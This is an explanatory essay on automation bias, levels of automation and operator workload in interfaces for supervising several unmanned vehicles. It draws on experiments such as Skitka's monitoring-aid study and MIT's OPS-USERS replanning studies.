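# Automation Bias and Accountability in Interfaces for Supervising Several Unmanned Vehicles

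## The job of supervising several unmanned vehicles, and how people come to over-rely on software

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and intervenes from time to time while a computer runs the control loop. The computer reads the sensors, compares the readings with the goal, and adjusts the engine, rudder or camera accordingly. Airline pilots on autopilot and power station operators work like this for much of a shift. Designers of unmanned vehicles (aircraft, boats and ground vehicles with nobody aboard) also want supervisory control because it might let one person run several vehicles at once. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a master's thesis at MIT, wrote that the military still needed a team of people for each vehicle, and that researchers hoped to reverse that ratio.

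One person can't steer four vehicles by hand, so software called a planner proposes which vehicle does what, where and when, and which tasks to drop when there isn't time for all of them. The operator spends much of the job dealing with these proposals. If the planner is usually right, an operator who approves everything will usually be right too, and a log of mouse clicks doesn't show whether the operator studied a plan and agreed with it or clicked without reading. The difference becomes visible only when the planner is wrong. By then the operator is accountable for the decision, meaning they are expected to answer to others for it and justify it, whether or not they read the plan.

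### One operator's work on OPS-USERS

Researchers at MIT studied this job on a simulator called OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for Unmanned vehicles Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance). Hart describes the simulator in enough detail for a reader to follow one operator through a mission.

The operator supervises two unmanned helicopters, an unmanned boat and an armed unmanned aircraft. The mission is to search an area for hidden targets, track them, and destroy the hostile ones. The main screen is a map with symbols for vehicles, targets and tasks. A timeline below the map shows what each vehicle will do over the next five minutes, and a chat box in one corner shows messages from a command center.

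The operator does not steer the vehicles or choose which one takes a job. Tasks go to the group, and the planner assigns them to individual vehicles. Left alone, the vehicles search the map along routes they compute themselves. The operator can also right-click on a neglected spot to create a search task there, with a priority and a time window. This input is useful. Hart reports that in earlier experiments, systems with a human operator covered the whole map better than purely automated ones.

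When a vehicle detects something, a window opens. The operator pans across it until the target's symbol appears, labels the target hostile, unknown or friendly, and gives it a high, medium or low priority, using whatever the command center has sent by chat. The simulator makes this step much easier than it would be in the field, because the operator only has to recognize a symbol rather than interpret a grainy picture.

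Vehicles then keep returning to hostile and unknown targets to follow their movements. Once the armed aircraft has a hostile target in sight, a second window opens. The aircraft fires only after the operator finds the target in that window and clicks a red button to approve the launch.

In between, the planner keeps prompting the operator to approve new schedules in a window called the Schedule Comparison Tool, which shows three schedules as colored shapes. The gray one is the schedule the vehicles are following now, and the green one is the planner's newest proposal. The blue one is the operator's own, and the operator can drag an unassigned task into the middle of the window to see whether the planner can fit it in. Sometimes it can't, and sometimes adding the task pushes another one out. Each shape summarizes how much of the map its schedule would cover and what share of the high-, medium-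 and low-priority tasks it would complete.

The main screen also has a small plot that compares the mission score so far, in blue, with the score the planner predicts, in red. Red above blue means that accepting the proposed plan should improve matters. But the prediction comes from the planner's own scoring formula, which counts things like area covered, targets tracked and tasks completed. If the formula leaves out something important, the plot will make the plan look just as good. Some important information reaches the operator before the planner. For example, the news that an unknown target is friendly arrives as a chat message and doesn't affect the schedule until the operator changes the target's label.

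Going along with the planner is usually sensible. In an earlier experiment on OPS-USERS with 33 participants, prompts to replan came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds in ten-minute missions, and people who followed the prompts performed better than those who replanned when they saw fit. (Hart's own experiment lasted four quiet hours, to study boredom.) So an interface has to help its operator find the few proposals that deserve distrust, rather than simply teach distrust of the software.

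### Ten levels of automation

Researchers usually describe the division of a decision between person and computer on a ten-step scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at MIT, published it in 1978, and a paper of 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave it the form that most later work uses. In paraphrase:

| Level | What the computer does | The operator's part |
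|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Works out the options, decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses and acts |
| **3** | **Narrows the options to a few** | Chooses from the short list and acts |
| **4** | **Suggests one option** | Follows the suggestion or does something else |
| **5** | **Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves** | Approves or refuses |
| **6** | **Carries out its suggestion unless the operator vetoes it in time** | Stops the action or lets it run |
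| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it decides to | May never learn of the action |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | None |

Most of the argument about supervising vehicles concerns levels 3 to 6, because at those levels a person and a computer both contribute to the same decision.

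A single interface can have several levels of automation. On OPS-USERS, the vehicles choose their own routes without the operator's approval, which is level 7 or above. Launching a weapon is level 5. Scheduling is also level 5 if the operator just accepts the green schedule, but it is less automated if the operator builds a blue one by trying out tasks. Because the level depends on the decision, assigning one level to a whole system is not very informative.

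The popular phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" mark the border between levels 5 and 6. An operator in the loop must approve the computer's action before it happens, which engineers call management by consent. An operator on the loop watches and can stop an action that otherwise goes ahead, which engineers call management by exception. Cummings, who later supervised Hart's thesis, writes in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that the American Patriot air-defense missile system used management by exception when it shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war, and that its operators had ten seconds to veto.

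I don't think we can read the scale as a measure of human control that decreases from the top of the table to the bottom.

The scale records who acts last, but not how much the operator knows or how long they have to decide. An operator at level 5 who gets an approval window every few seconds and no picture of the target has more formal authority than an operator at level 6 who has ten minutes and a clear view, but probably has less effect on what happens.

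### Brittleness, automation bias and complacency

Planning algorithms tend to be brittle, meaning that they fail when a relevant factor lies outside what their designers built them to consider. Hart attributes this to optimization software accounting only for variables that someone could quantify and code in advance, and Cummings adds that the world is too noisy for any algorithm to respond correctly every time. When a brittle planner fails, it gives no warning, and its schedule looks like any other. Brittleness is the main technical reason for keeping a person in the system, and that person is needed precisely when the software looks normal but is wrong.

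Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without seeking or heeding contrary information. It leads to two kinds of error:

- An error of omission is missing a problem because the automation did not announce it. On OPS-USERS, that would be an operator who overlooks an unsearched corner of the map because no prompt ever mentioned it.
- An error of commission is following a wrong automated recommendation although contrary evidence was available. That would be an operator who approves a launch after the chat box has identified the target as friendly.

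The launch counts as automation bias only if the operator had evidence available that the target was friendly. If neither the chat box nor anything else on the screen could have shown this, the launch is still a disaster, but a more attentive operator would have done no better.

Complacency, a concept closely related to automation bias, means checking automation less often than its reliability warrants. The two were first studied separately. Researchers studying complacency mostly had participants monitor an automated process while busy with other tasks, and counted the failures they missed. Those studying automation bias gave participants an aid that recommended decisions. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey brought the two together and argued that they overlap because attention is central to both.

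Their account is roughly that an operator with several tasks has to ration attention, and can save some by checking a reliable aid less often. Every time the operator skips a check and nothing goes wrong, the skipping looks justified, so the habit grows. This does no harm until the automation fails. Then the operator misses the failure or accepts a wrong recommendation, depending on what the automation was doing. The review found both problems in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice does not cure complacency.

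An operator can miss evidence that contradicts the computer by not opening the window that shows it, or by looking at it without taking it in. An operator can also take in the evidence and side with the computer anyway, which is less a lapse of attention than a judgment about which source to believe. These problems call for different remedies. Making the evidence easier to reach should help operators who don't open the window, but it may do nothing for those who take in the evidence and still believe the computer.

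### The monitoring-aid experiment

The best-known measurement of automation bias comes from an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

Eighty undergraduates worked alone at a simple flight simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitoring panel that announced these events and recommended a response. Unlike a modern planner, this aid only displayed scripted messages. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty directives, and that the gauges and map were always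 accurate.

The aid worked properly on 88 of the 100 events, failed to announce six, and on another six recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers counted an omission error only when a participant made no response, so even pressing a wrong button counted as noticing the event. They counted a commission error when a participant followed the aid's wrong recommendation.

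| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses on the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The percentages in the first two rows are the ones that later writers quote. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) printed them in an account of the study, and Cummings used them in a paper of 2004. They agree with Skitka's averages. (The discussion in the NASA report credits the aided group with 65% accuracy on the unannounced events, which can't be right: 2.44 misses out of six is 59% accuracy, and only that figure fits the group's total of 88.67. The 65 was probably a slip for the other error rate.)

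Cummings's 2006 paper reports that 39 out of 40 subjects committed errors of commission, which looks far worse than 65%. Both figures can be true, because 65% is a share of opportunities and 39 out of 40 is a share of people. Cummings's count is slightly off, though. The percentages in Skitka's chart fit a group of 39, one of whom followed none of the wrong directives, so the original supports 38 out of 39. Working back from the same chart, two people followed one wrong directive, seven followed two, six followed three, five followed four, nine followed five, and nine followed all six. Cummings's statement that the subjects "almost always" obeyed the aid therefore fits fewer than half of them, and ten of the 39 followed two or fewer wrong directives.

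The bottom rows of the table, which get too little attention, show that the group with the aid did better overall, by about five events in a hundred, because the aid helped on ordinary events and those were the great majority. A rough calculation from Skitka's averages suggests that this advantage would have vanished if the aid had failed on about 20 events in a hundred instead of 12 and people had behaved as before, though people may well check a worse aid more often. The calculation also counts all errors equally. A supervisor of armed vehicles can't do that, because a few more well-timed searches do not make up for firing a missile at a friendly target.

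The participants over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was about 81%. This fits an explanation based on attention better than one based on mistaken belief. It also casts doubt on whether simply warning people that the software is fallible would help, since these participants had been warned and, by their own estimates, believed the warning.

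In the questionnaires, participants who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints also tended to follow more of its wrong directives (r = 0.66). The correlation is strong for this kind of study, but it is based on 39 people who answered afterward, and some of them may have been trying to make sense of what they had just done. Skitka also told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts, and the article compares the computer to a teammate others can rely on.

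Some obvious remedies did badly in a second experiment in the Skitka report, with 144 students and the same kind of aid. Adding a second crew member made no difference to errors of omission or commission, and neither did putting the word "Verify" next to every directive. Telling participants that they must verify directives did not reliably reduce errors of commission. Training that explained automation bias did reduce them. Participants who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives out of six, against 3.84 after the ordinary training. They still followed more than two in five, and the training had no effect on omissions.

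These numbers may not carry over exactly to someone supervising real vehicles. The rates surely depend on the task, and the participants were students earning course credit in an experiment where nobody could get hurt. But professional pilots make similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although five other indicators of fire were available and the same pilots wrote afterwards that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Checking the software was also easier in the student experiment than it is on OPS-USERS, because the contrary evidence was always right and was on the same screen, where participants could see it at a glance. A supervisor of four vehicles may have to open another window, compare two schedules, and weigh a chat message that could be mistaken.

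Every student with the aid had full authority over the buttons and was free to ignore a wrong directive, but most of them repeatedly followed wrong ones. The operator on OPS-USERS is in the same position with the red launch button, and Cummings worries that such an interface can also become a "moral buffer", which lets users distance themselves from the harm they cause. A right to refuse is easy to write into a specification, but anyone who designs or judges one of these interfaces has the harder task of working out when an operator with formal authority has real influence on the outcome.

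## Choosing what the software may decide

A designer determines much of the operator's influence in advance by choosing which decisions to give to the software. The usual method splits each decision into stages. The 2000 paper that gave the ten-level scale its common form describes four: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Software can do anywhere from a little to nearly all of the work at each stage.

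NASA slides give the example of an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. At the analysis stage, a less automated version shows every nearby aircraft, while a more automated version shows only the most likely threat. At the decision stage, the less automated version suggests climbing or turning left, while the more automated one tells the pilot to climb. The stages also affect each other, because being free to choose any maneuver helps a pilot little if the software has left the dangerous aircraft off the display.

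### Working through the functions

For a team of unmanned vehicles, the designer lists the functions (routing, search, identification, assigning vehicles to tasks, releasing weapons) and picks a level of automation for each of the four stages of each function. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) described a test system with separate levels for allocating tasks, planning routes, analyzing images and controlling weapons.

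The software has to make some decisions, whatever its faults, because a person can't make them in time. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, points out that a person working through a large team one aircraft at a time can't pick every route, resolve every collision and restore every broken radio link before the situation changes again. For slower decisions, the designer can ask whether the software has access to everything the decision depends on.

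In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain worked through this question for the U.S. Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles. When a new target appeared, such as an air-defense launcher that had just begun transmitting, the controller had to choose a missile to send there. Cummings and Guerlain diagrammed each step of this decision and what the controller would know after completing it. They then examined what knowledge the controller would lose if a computer did the step instead.

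Finding the missiles that could reach the target is tedious and follows fixed rules, such as whether a missile has enough fuel and the right warhead. Automating this step doesn't deprive the controller of knowledge needed for a later step, so it was assigned level 7, where the software does the work and reports the result. When choosing one missile from the candidates, the controller may have information that the algorithm can't take into account, such as news that a second target will probably appear soon or that one missile's communications are failing.

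Cummings and Guerlain tested the choice on 64 students, using a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student did one trial with icons ranking three candidate missiles and one without. The icons made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. For half of the students, the algorithm's recommendation was wrong because it couldn't use a piece of intelligence, and these students did significantly worse than those who got correct advice. This looks like automation bias, but the extra fact may simply have made the scenario harder, with or without icons, and Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their tests don't establish cause and effect. They kept level 7 for finding candidates but used level 1, which gives no recommendation, for choosing among them until they knew more about how controllers decide.

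The same reasoning gives a plausible allocation for OPS-USERS, the simulator with two helicopters, a boat and an armed aircraft:

| Function | Gathering information | Analyzing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Software | Software | Level 7: software picks routes and displays them | Software |
| Search | Software | Software marks neglected areas | Level 7, but the operator can add search tasks | Software |
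| Assigning vehicles | Software, plus news from the operator | Software compares schedules | Level 5, or lower if the operator builds a schedule | Software, after approval |
| Identification | Software collects images and messages | Operator, with the evidence side by side | Level 1: operator chooses the label | Operator enters it |
| Weapon release | Software collects the latest evidence | Operator, with software pointing out conflicts | Level 1: operator chooses whether to attack | Level 5: software fires after approval |

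Identification gets a low level of automation because mistakes there carry through to weapon release. Once a friendly vehicle is labeled "hostile," every later screen makes an attack look reasonable. The allocation in the table also changes how an attack begins. On the simulator, the approval window opens by itself, which prompts the operator to look for a reason to stop. Under the table's allocation, the operator must first choose the target, which takes longer but requires a reason to attack.

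Some experimental evidence supports leaving weapon release to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation, and partial automation in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots with partial automation responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots with full automation. They were flying rather than supervising several vehicles, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it suggests that leaving this decision to a person need not reduce attention to other tasks.

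### Performance when the automation works and when it fails

Johnson (2025), writing about joint work by people and machines, describes a clear trade-off in earlier research. More automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but it leaves people less aware of the situation and less able to recover from failures. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work within a stage or extends to later stages.

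In the meta-analysis, the degree of automation had a rank correlation of +0.51 with routine performance, on a scale from −1 to +1. When the automation broke down and people had to take over by hand, the correlation with performance was −0.34. Both effects were stronger in six experiments where the automation went from helping people analyze a situation to helping them choose an action, with correlations of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. In the table above, that boundary falls between software that collects the evidence about a target and software that recommends an attack.

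The −0.90 needs some caution, though. Only two of those six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and students were the participants in 14 of the 18. The breakdowns were also complete, so people had to do the whole task by hand. We can therefore infer little from the breakdown figures about a brittle planner, which keeps producing schedules when it is wrong.

Some recent multi-vehicle research concerns displays rather than how decisions are divided between operator and software. For example, *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) had 18 participants watch ground and aerial vehicles for hazards, and compared visual displays, touch signals and a combination of both. The fullest account of experiments that varied the level of automation is *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff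 and Calhoun, 2013), a U.S. Air Force report on a series of studies using the ALOA simulation.

In the first of these studies, participants supervised one or three aircraft, with routing automated at one of three levels. They took longer to complete the routing task at the high level because they spent time checking an aid they knew could be wrong. This appears to be the only experiment in the 2014 meta-analysis in which routine performance got worse with more automation. It suggests that recommendations may not let an operator supervise more vehicles, since checking them can take up the time they save.

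In another study, participants assigned new imaging jobs to aircraft and then rerouted the aircraft to do them, with each task at either a low or a high level of automation. They finished both tasks faster when the two levels were similar. A harder version of the experiment found the same advantage on several tasks, along with signs of mode errors, in which a person acts on a false belief about the automation's current setting. After a run of reliable trials at the high level, participants also missed a routing error. The router's reliability affected their performance less at the low level, where they did more of the work themselves.

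These findings complicate the advice to choose a level for each function separately. In the table, routing has level 7 and assignment level 5, though the two tasks follow each other closely. A designer could reduce the risk of confusion by presenting an assignment and its routes as one plan for approval, and by keeping a sharp difference in level for weapon release, which has its own window. Still, the experiments may overstate how often a trained operator would lose track. Sibley, Coyne and Morrison (2014), in *Research Considerations for Managing Future Unmanned Systems*, note that researchers built ALOA and similar simulators for untrained people to learn quickly, and that most studies give participants six or seven tasks a minute. Real missions also include long stretches when almost nothing happens.

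### When a recommendation is worth having

A designer can estimate how reliable a recommendation has to be before it helps. Suppose an operator working alone makes the right decision 85% of the time. With a recommendation, the operator is right 97% of the time when the advice is right, and 35% of the time when it is wrong. The numbers are illustrative, but 35% is also how often Skitka's students avoided following a wrong directive. If the advice is right a share *r* of the time, the operator's overall accuracy is

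0.97*r* + 0.35(1 − *r*).

This is higher than 0.85 only if *r* is greater than 0.50/0.62, or about 81%. An aid that is right 80% of the time would therefore make this operator perform very slightly worse.

Improving the planner can also raise the threshold. If operators respond to a better planner by checking it less, their accuracy when its advice is wrong might drop from 35% to 20%, and the threshold would rise to 84%. A brittle planner may also be much less reliable in the field than in rehearsed scenarios, so the designer needs to use its field reliability.

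So far the calculation counts all mistakes equally. To separate them, suppose the decision is whether to attack, so that a mistake is either a wrong strike or a missed target. Suppose also that one in five mistakes is a wrong strike when the operator works alone or gets correct advice, but that half are wrong strikes when the advice is wrong, because some of that advice is to attack friendly vehicles. Per 100 decisions, this gives:

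| | Wrong strikes | Missed targets |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 3 | 12 |
| Correct recommendation | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Wrong recommendation | 32.5 | 32.5 |

If a wrong strike costs *k* times as much as a missed target, the recommendation breaks even when

*r*(2.4 + 0.6*k*) + (1 − *r*)(32.5 + 32.5*k*) = 12 + 3*k*.

If a wrong strike is as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 81%, as before. It rises to 89% if a wrong strike is five times as bad, 90% if it is ten times as bad, and 92% if it is a hundred times as bad. The threshold levels off because the operator working alone also makes some wrong strikes, and those count more heavily too.

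The severity of a wrong strike affects the threshold here only because bad advice changes the mix of mistakes. If one in five mistakes in every row were a wrong strike, the threshold would stay at 81% however bad a wrong strike was. The threshold can even be lower for a planner that usually errs toward holding fire. If only one in ten mistakes after wrong advice were a wrong strike, and a wrong strike were ten times as bad as a missed target, the planner would need to be right only about 71% of the time. So to judge a weapon recommendation, the designer needs to know how often the planner is right, which way it tends to err, and how often operators follow its wrong advice.

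### Letting the level change during a mission

A fixed level of automation has to suit both quiet and busy periods. Adaptive automation changes the level as conditions change, usually giving the software more to do when the operator is struggling. Ruff and Calhoun list possible triggers for the change: a critical event, a drop in the operator's performance, a physiological signal, a prediction from a model of the operator's thinking, or a combination of these.

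Their project tested performance as the trigger for changing the level of automation. The software tracked how participants did on five types of task and adjusted the level for one of them, image analysis. Compared with a fixed level, this improved performance on image analysis and on other tasks, and participants preferred it. But the level rose more often than it fell, because participants did better with more help and their scores rarely triggered a decrease. This tended to leave them at the high levels, where complacency is most likely. The researchers then made a decrease easier to trigger than an increase. With this change, participants stayed at lower levels and were still faster and more accurate at image analysis than with a fixed level.

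But the changes might have helped because any change made people pay attention, not because they came when participants needed them. To find out, the researchers compared performance-based changes with changes made on a schedule, at a frequency taken from an earlier study. Across 24 participants, performance did not differ significantly between the two groups. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, and the performance-based group also had more changes, so the groups differed in more than timing. Still, the result leaves little support for the main claim made for this kind of adaptive automation, that it helps operators when they need it.

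*Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance* (Miller, 2013), a related Air Force thesis, compared a trigger that gave more weight to high-priority tasks with one that treated all tasks equally. The weighting did not significantly change the overall performance of operator and software, but it made participants significantly less surprised by what the automation did.

Reducing surprise is worthwhile even if the scores stay the same. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for supervising drone fleets, describes changes of control as among the most mentally demanding events in supervisory control, and warns of mode errors and of operators too disengaged to step in promptly. Suppose the OPS-USERS software moved scheduling from level 5 to level 6 during a busy period. An operator who missed the change might not respond to a doubtful schedule, believing it needed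 approval, and the vehicles would carry it out.

Another option is to let the operator set the level of automation, though this gives the operator an extra task. In an experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, participants who chose the level were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the display than participants with adaptive automation, but slightly slower at image analysis. Their choice also depended heavily on personality. Highly extraverted participants picked the level that let the software act unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones picked a level that required their consent. That difference may be acceptable for sorting images, but for weapon release it would mean that an operator's personality affected how much control they had over a missile, so the designer should fix that level in advance.

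### The dispute over levels

Some researchers doubt that levels of automation are much use to designers. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The operators ran test procedures by hand or with a computerized procedure system at one of three levels. Higher levels did not make the operators significantly worse at handling faults, and improved their situation awareness as the experiment measured it. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

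Jamieson and Skraaning also raised a more general objection in an earlier response to Kaber, another automation researcher. They argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behavior emerges unpredictably from many interacting parts. If so, designers can't use results from simple tasks to predict how people will perform in a control room. It would be better to draw design principles from studies of real, complex work.

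Wickens and colleagues reply that the nuclear experiment didn't test their claim, because the fault was a valve that failed to close and the procedure system kept working. An equivalent test on OPS-USERS would be an engine failure on one helicopter while the planner was working correctly, and nobody would expect a good planner to make that failure harder to handle. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during a failure. It measured situation awareness by whether operators knew which readings mattered, and Wickens and colleagues say it should have measured whether they knew what the readings were. They add that there may have been too few crews to detect a difference, and that the operators' own ratings suggested they felt more out of the loop at higher levels of automation.

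The point about the valve seems to rule out reading the experiment as a refutation. But it doesn't show that the 2014 results, which came mostly from students, apply to trained crews, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex systems in real work settings. Meanwhile, wrongly including attack recommendations is a more serious mistake than wrongly withholding them. Including them makes wrong strikes more likely if the trade-off applies to trained operators, while withholding them sacrifices some speed if it doesn't.

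The numbers on the scale are also less exact than they look. Cummings and Guerlain call recommending the best three missiles level 4 in one part of their paper, but in another they test an aid that ranks three missiles and call it level 2. On the ten-level scale, narrowing the options to a few is level 3. Ruff and Calhoun similarly ask whether offering alternatives for an assignment is the same level as offering alternatives for a route. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that both simplifying and elaborating the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Two teams could still agree on "level 3" and build different screens, so a specification needs to describe what the operator sees, what the software leaves out, and who makes the choice.

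## Setting how many vehicles one person supervises

Once a designer has chosen which decisions go to the operator, the number of vehicles largely determines how often those decisions arrive. An operator with too many vehicles has to keep some of them waiting or approve requests without reading them. Designers usually start by estimating fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can serve in turn.

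### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work usefully without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it when it needs attention. Then

vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a vehicle can search for 300 seconds before it needs a decision from the operator, and each decision takes 30 seconds. While it searches, the operator can spend 30 seconds on each of ten other vehicles and return to the first just as it needs another decision. So the estimate is that one operator can supervise 300/30 + 1 = 11 vehicles.

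But an operator with 11 vehicles has no spare time, because each vehicle takes 30 seconds out of every 330. Utilization is the share of a shift that an operator spends on tasks in the interface, not counting monitoring. Hart cites earlier research in which supervisors performed significantly worse once utilization exceeded 70%. Staying under 70% in this example lowers the maximum from 11 vehicles to seven.

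### Adding the time vehicles spend waiting

The formula also assumes that the operator turns to a vehicle the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that any estimate has to include the time vehicles wait for their operator, because long waits could make the whole system fail. They added waiting time to the denominator:

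vehicles per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each interaction involves 45 seconds of waiting, the example becomes 300/75 + 1, or five vehicles.

Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a set of MIT course slides on the paper, list three sources of waiting. A vehicle waits while the operator works out what is wrong and fixes it. It waits in a queue while the operator deals with other vehicles. And it waits when something has changed and the operator hasn't yet responded, which is a loss of situation awareness. (A designer who has already counted the operator's thinking as interaction time shouldn't count it again as waiting.)

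In a simulation of identical, independent aircraft, Cummings and Mitchell found that waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Lost situation awareness caused most of the delay. They also tried management by exception, in which the software acts unless the operator vetoes. This should shorten the queue and the interactions, but capacity still fell by 36% because operators needed time to notice and understand what had changed. In the example, a 36% cut would leave seven vehicles and a 67% cut would leave three.

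The new formula needs some care, because it counts the time a vehicle waits, and the operator may be free for part of that time. With five vehicles and 45 seconds of waiting, the operator is busy for only 40% of the shift. A manager who added vehicles to fill the other 60% would make the waits longer and leave the operator less time to look for problems that no vehicle has reported.

### When several vehicles need help at once

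Averages hide the fact that requests bunch together. Queueing theory has a standard model for this, originally for one repairer who looks after several machines. Suppose that each vehicle still runs for 300 seconds on average and takes 30 seconds on average to deal with, but that both times vary randomly and the operator handles one request at a time. The model then gives:

| Vehicles | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait in the queue | Requests that wait over a minute |
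|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 14 seconds | 8% |
| 8 | 66% | 33 seconds | 21% |
| 11 | 84% | 64 seconds | 42% |

With 11 vehicles, the operator is free for about a sixth of the shift, yet two in five requests wait more than a minute. That delay is minor if a helicopter just hovers and burns a little extra fuel. But if the software acts after one minute unless the operator vetoes the action, many actions will go ahead before the operator has looked at them.

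The queue also makes Cummings and Mitchell's formula circular, since the waiting time depends on the number of vehicles the formula is supposed to predict. Putting the 64-second wait into the formula gives four vehicles, but four vehicles would produce a wait of only about 10 seconds, which gives eight. The number of vehicles that produces the wait matches the number the formula gives somewhere between six and seven. This estimate includes only the wait in the queue, and an operator who is slow to notice problems could manage fewer.

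### How a busy schedule turns review into approval

So far the interaction time has been fixed at 30 seconds, but the operator can change it. An operator with four requests in the queue can read each one properly and fall further behind, or approve each one in five seconds and catch up. If the planner is usually right, quick approval rarely causes trouble, so it tends to become a habit.

The fan-out formula makes less checking look like an improvement, because shorter interaction times raise the estimated number of vehicles one person can supervise. If a designer takes the interaction time from the logs of operators who approve everything in five seconds, the estimate becomes 300/5 + 1, or 61 vehicles. By the same calculation, the participants in the ALOA simulation who slowed down to check the software's routes would lower the estimate for their interface.

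Interaction times should therefore come from operators who caught the planner's mistakes. The designer can also reverse the calculation to find how much time a given number of vehicles leaves for each decision. If the neglect time is 300 seconds and the operator should be busy 70% of the time, five vehicles leave about 49 seconds per decision, 11 leave about 20, and 20 leave about 11. An operator may well be able to approve a new search route in 11 seconds, but it seems very unlikely that they could compare an image of a target with the last few chat messages in that time, especially if they had just been thinking about another vehicle.

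### The replanning experiment

The fan-out formula also assumes that each vehicle needs the operator's attention separately. Operators using OPS-USERS, the MIT simulator, however, assign tasks to the whole group and review one shared schedule, so their workload can change a lot while the number of vehicles stays the same.

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested how often operators should review an automated planner's schedule. The planner could produce a new schedule every few seconds, but the experimenters limited how often it could prompt operators to review one. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, if the planner had found a schedule it scored as better, a button turned green and a sound played. All 33 participants tried each interval, in ten-minute missions with four vehicles.

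Rapid replanning raised workload and made the system perform worse. At least a third of the participants ignored the planner's prompts to replan, and in surveys after each trial, about 35% reported frustration with the planner. Participants who replanned in step with the prompts performed significantly better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them. Cummings and colleagues describe operators who ignored the prompts and then replanned rapidly on their own, which gave them more to do and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

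Hart reports that when the software prompted participants to replan every 120 seconds, the slowest rate, even the cooperative ones replanned more often, possibly because they were bored.

This result supports looking at the planner's schedule when prompted, but it is little evidence for accepting that schedule. Following a prompt only meant opening the window that compares the schedules, and the participant could still reject the planner's schedule or change it. The experimenters also didn't assign people to follow the prompts or ignore them. Participants with video game experience cooperated more, and poor performance was associated with negative attitudes toward unmanned aircraft, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who follows prompts.

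In a follow-up, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 people a dial to set the interval between prompts, from one second to six minutes, or to turn the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute missions, with the interval initially set to 30 seconds in one, 45 in another and 120 in the third. Participants used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but the starting value strongly influenced their settings. The median of their average settings was 30 seconds when the interval started at 30, 45 when it started at 45, and about 93 when it started at 120.

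Participants found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the interval started at 30 seconds. They destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45. Utilization had differed significantly between the three conditions when the experimenters fixed the interval, but it didn't when participants could change the interval with a dial. Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let people regulate their own workload, but it didn't improve overall performance.

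The starting interval made no significant difference to how often participants opened the schedule window, on average, yet performance still suffered at 30 seconds. This suggests that part of the drop in performance comes from the interruption itself, not just from the time spent reviewing schedules. The fan-out formula has no term for the decision an operator must make on hearing the sound, even if the operator decides to carry on identifying a target.

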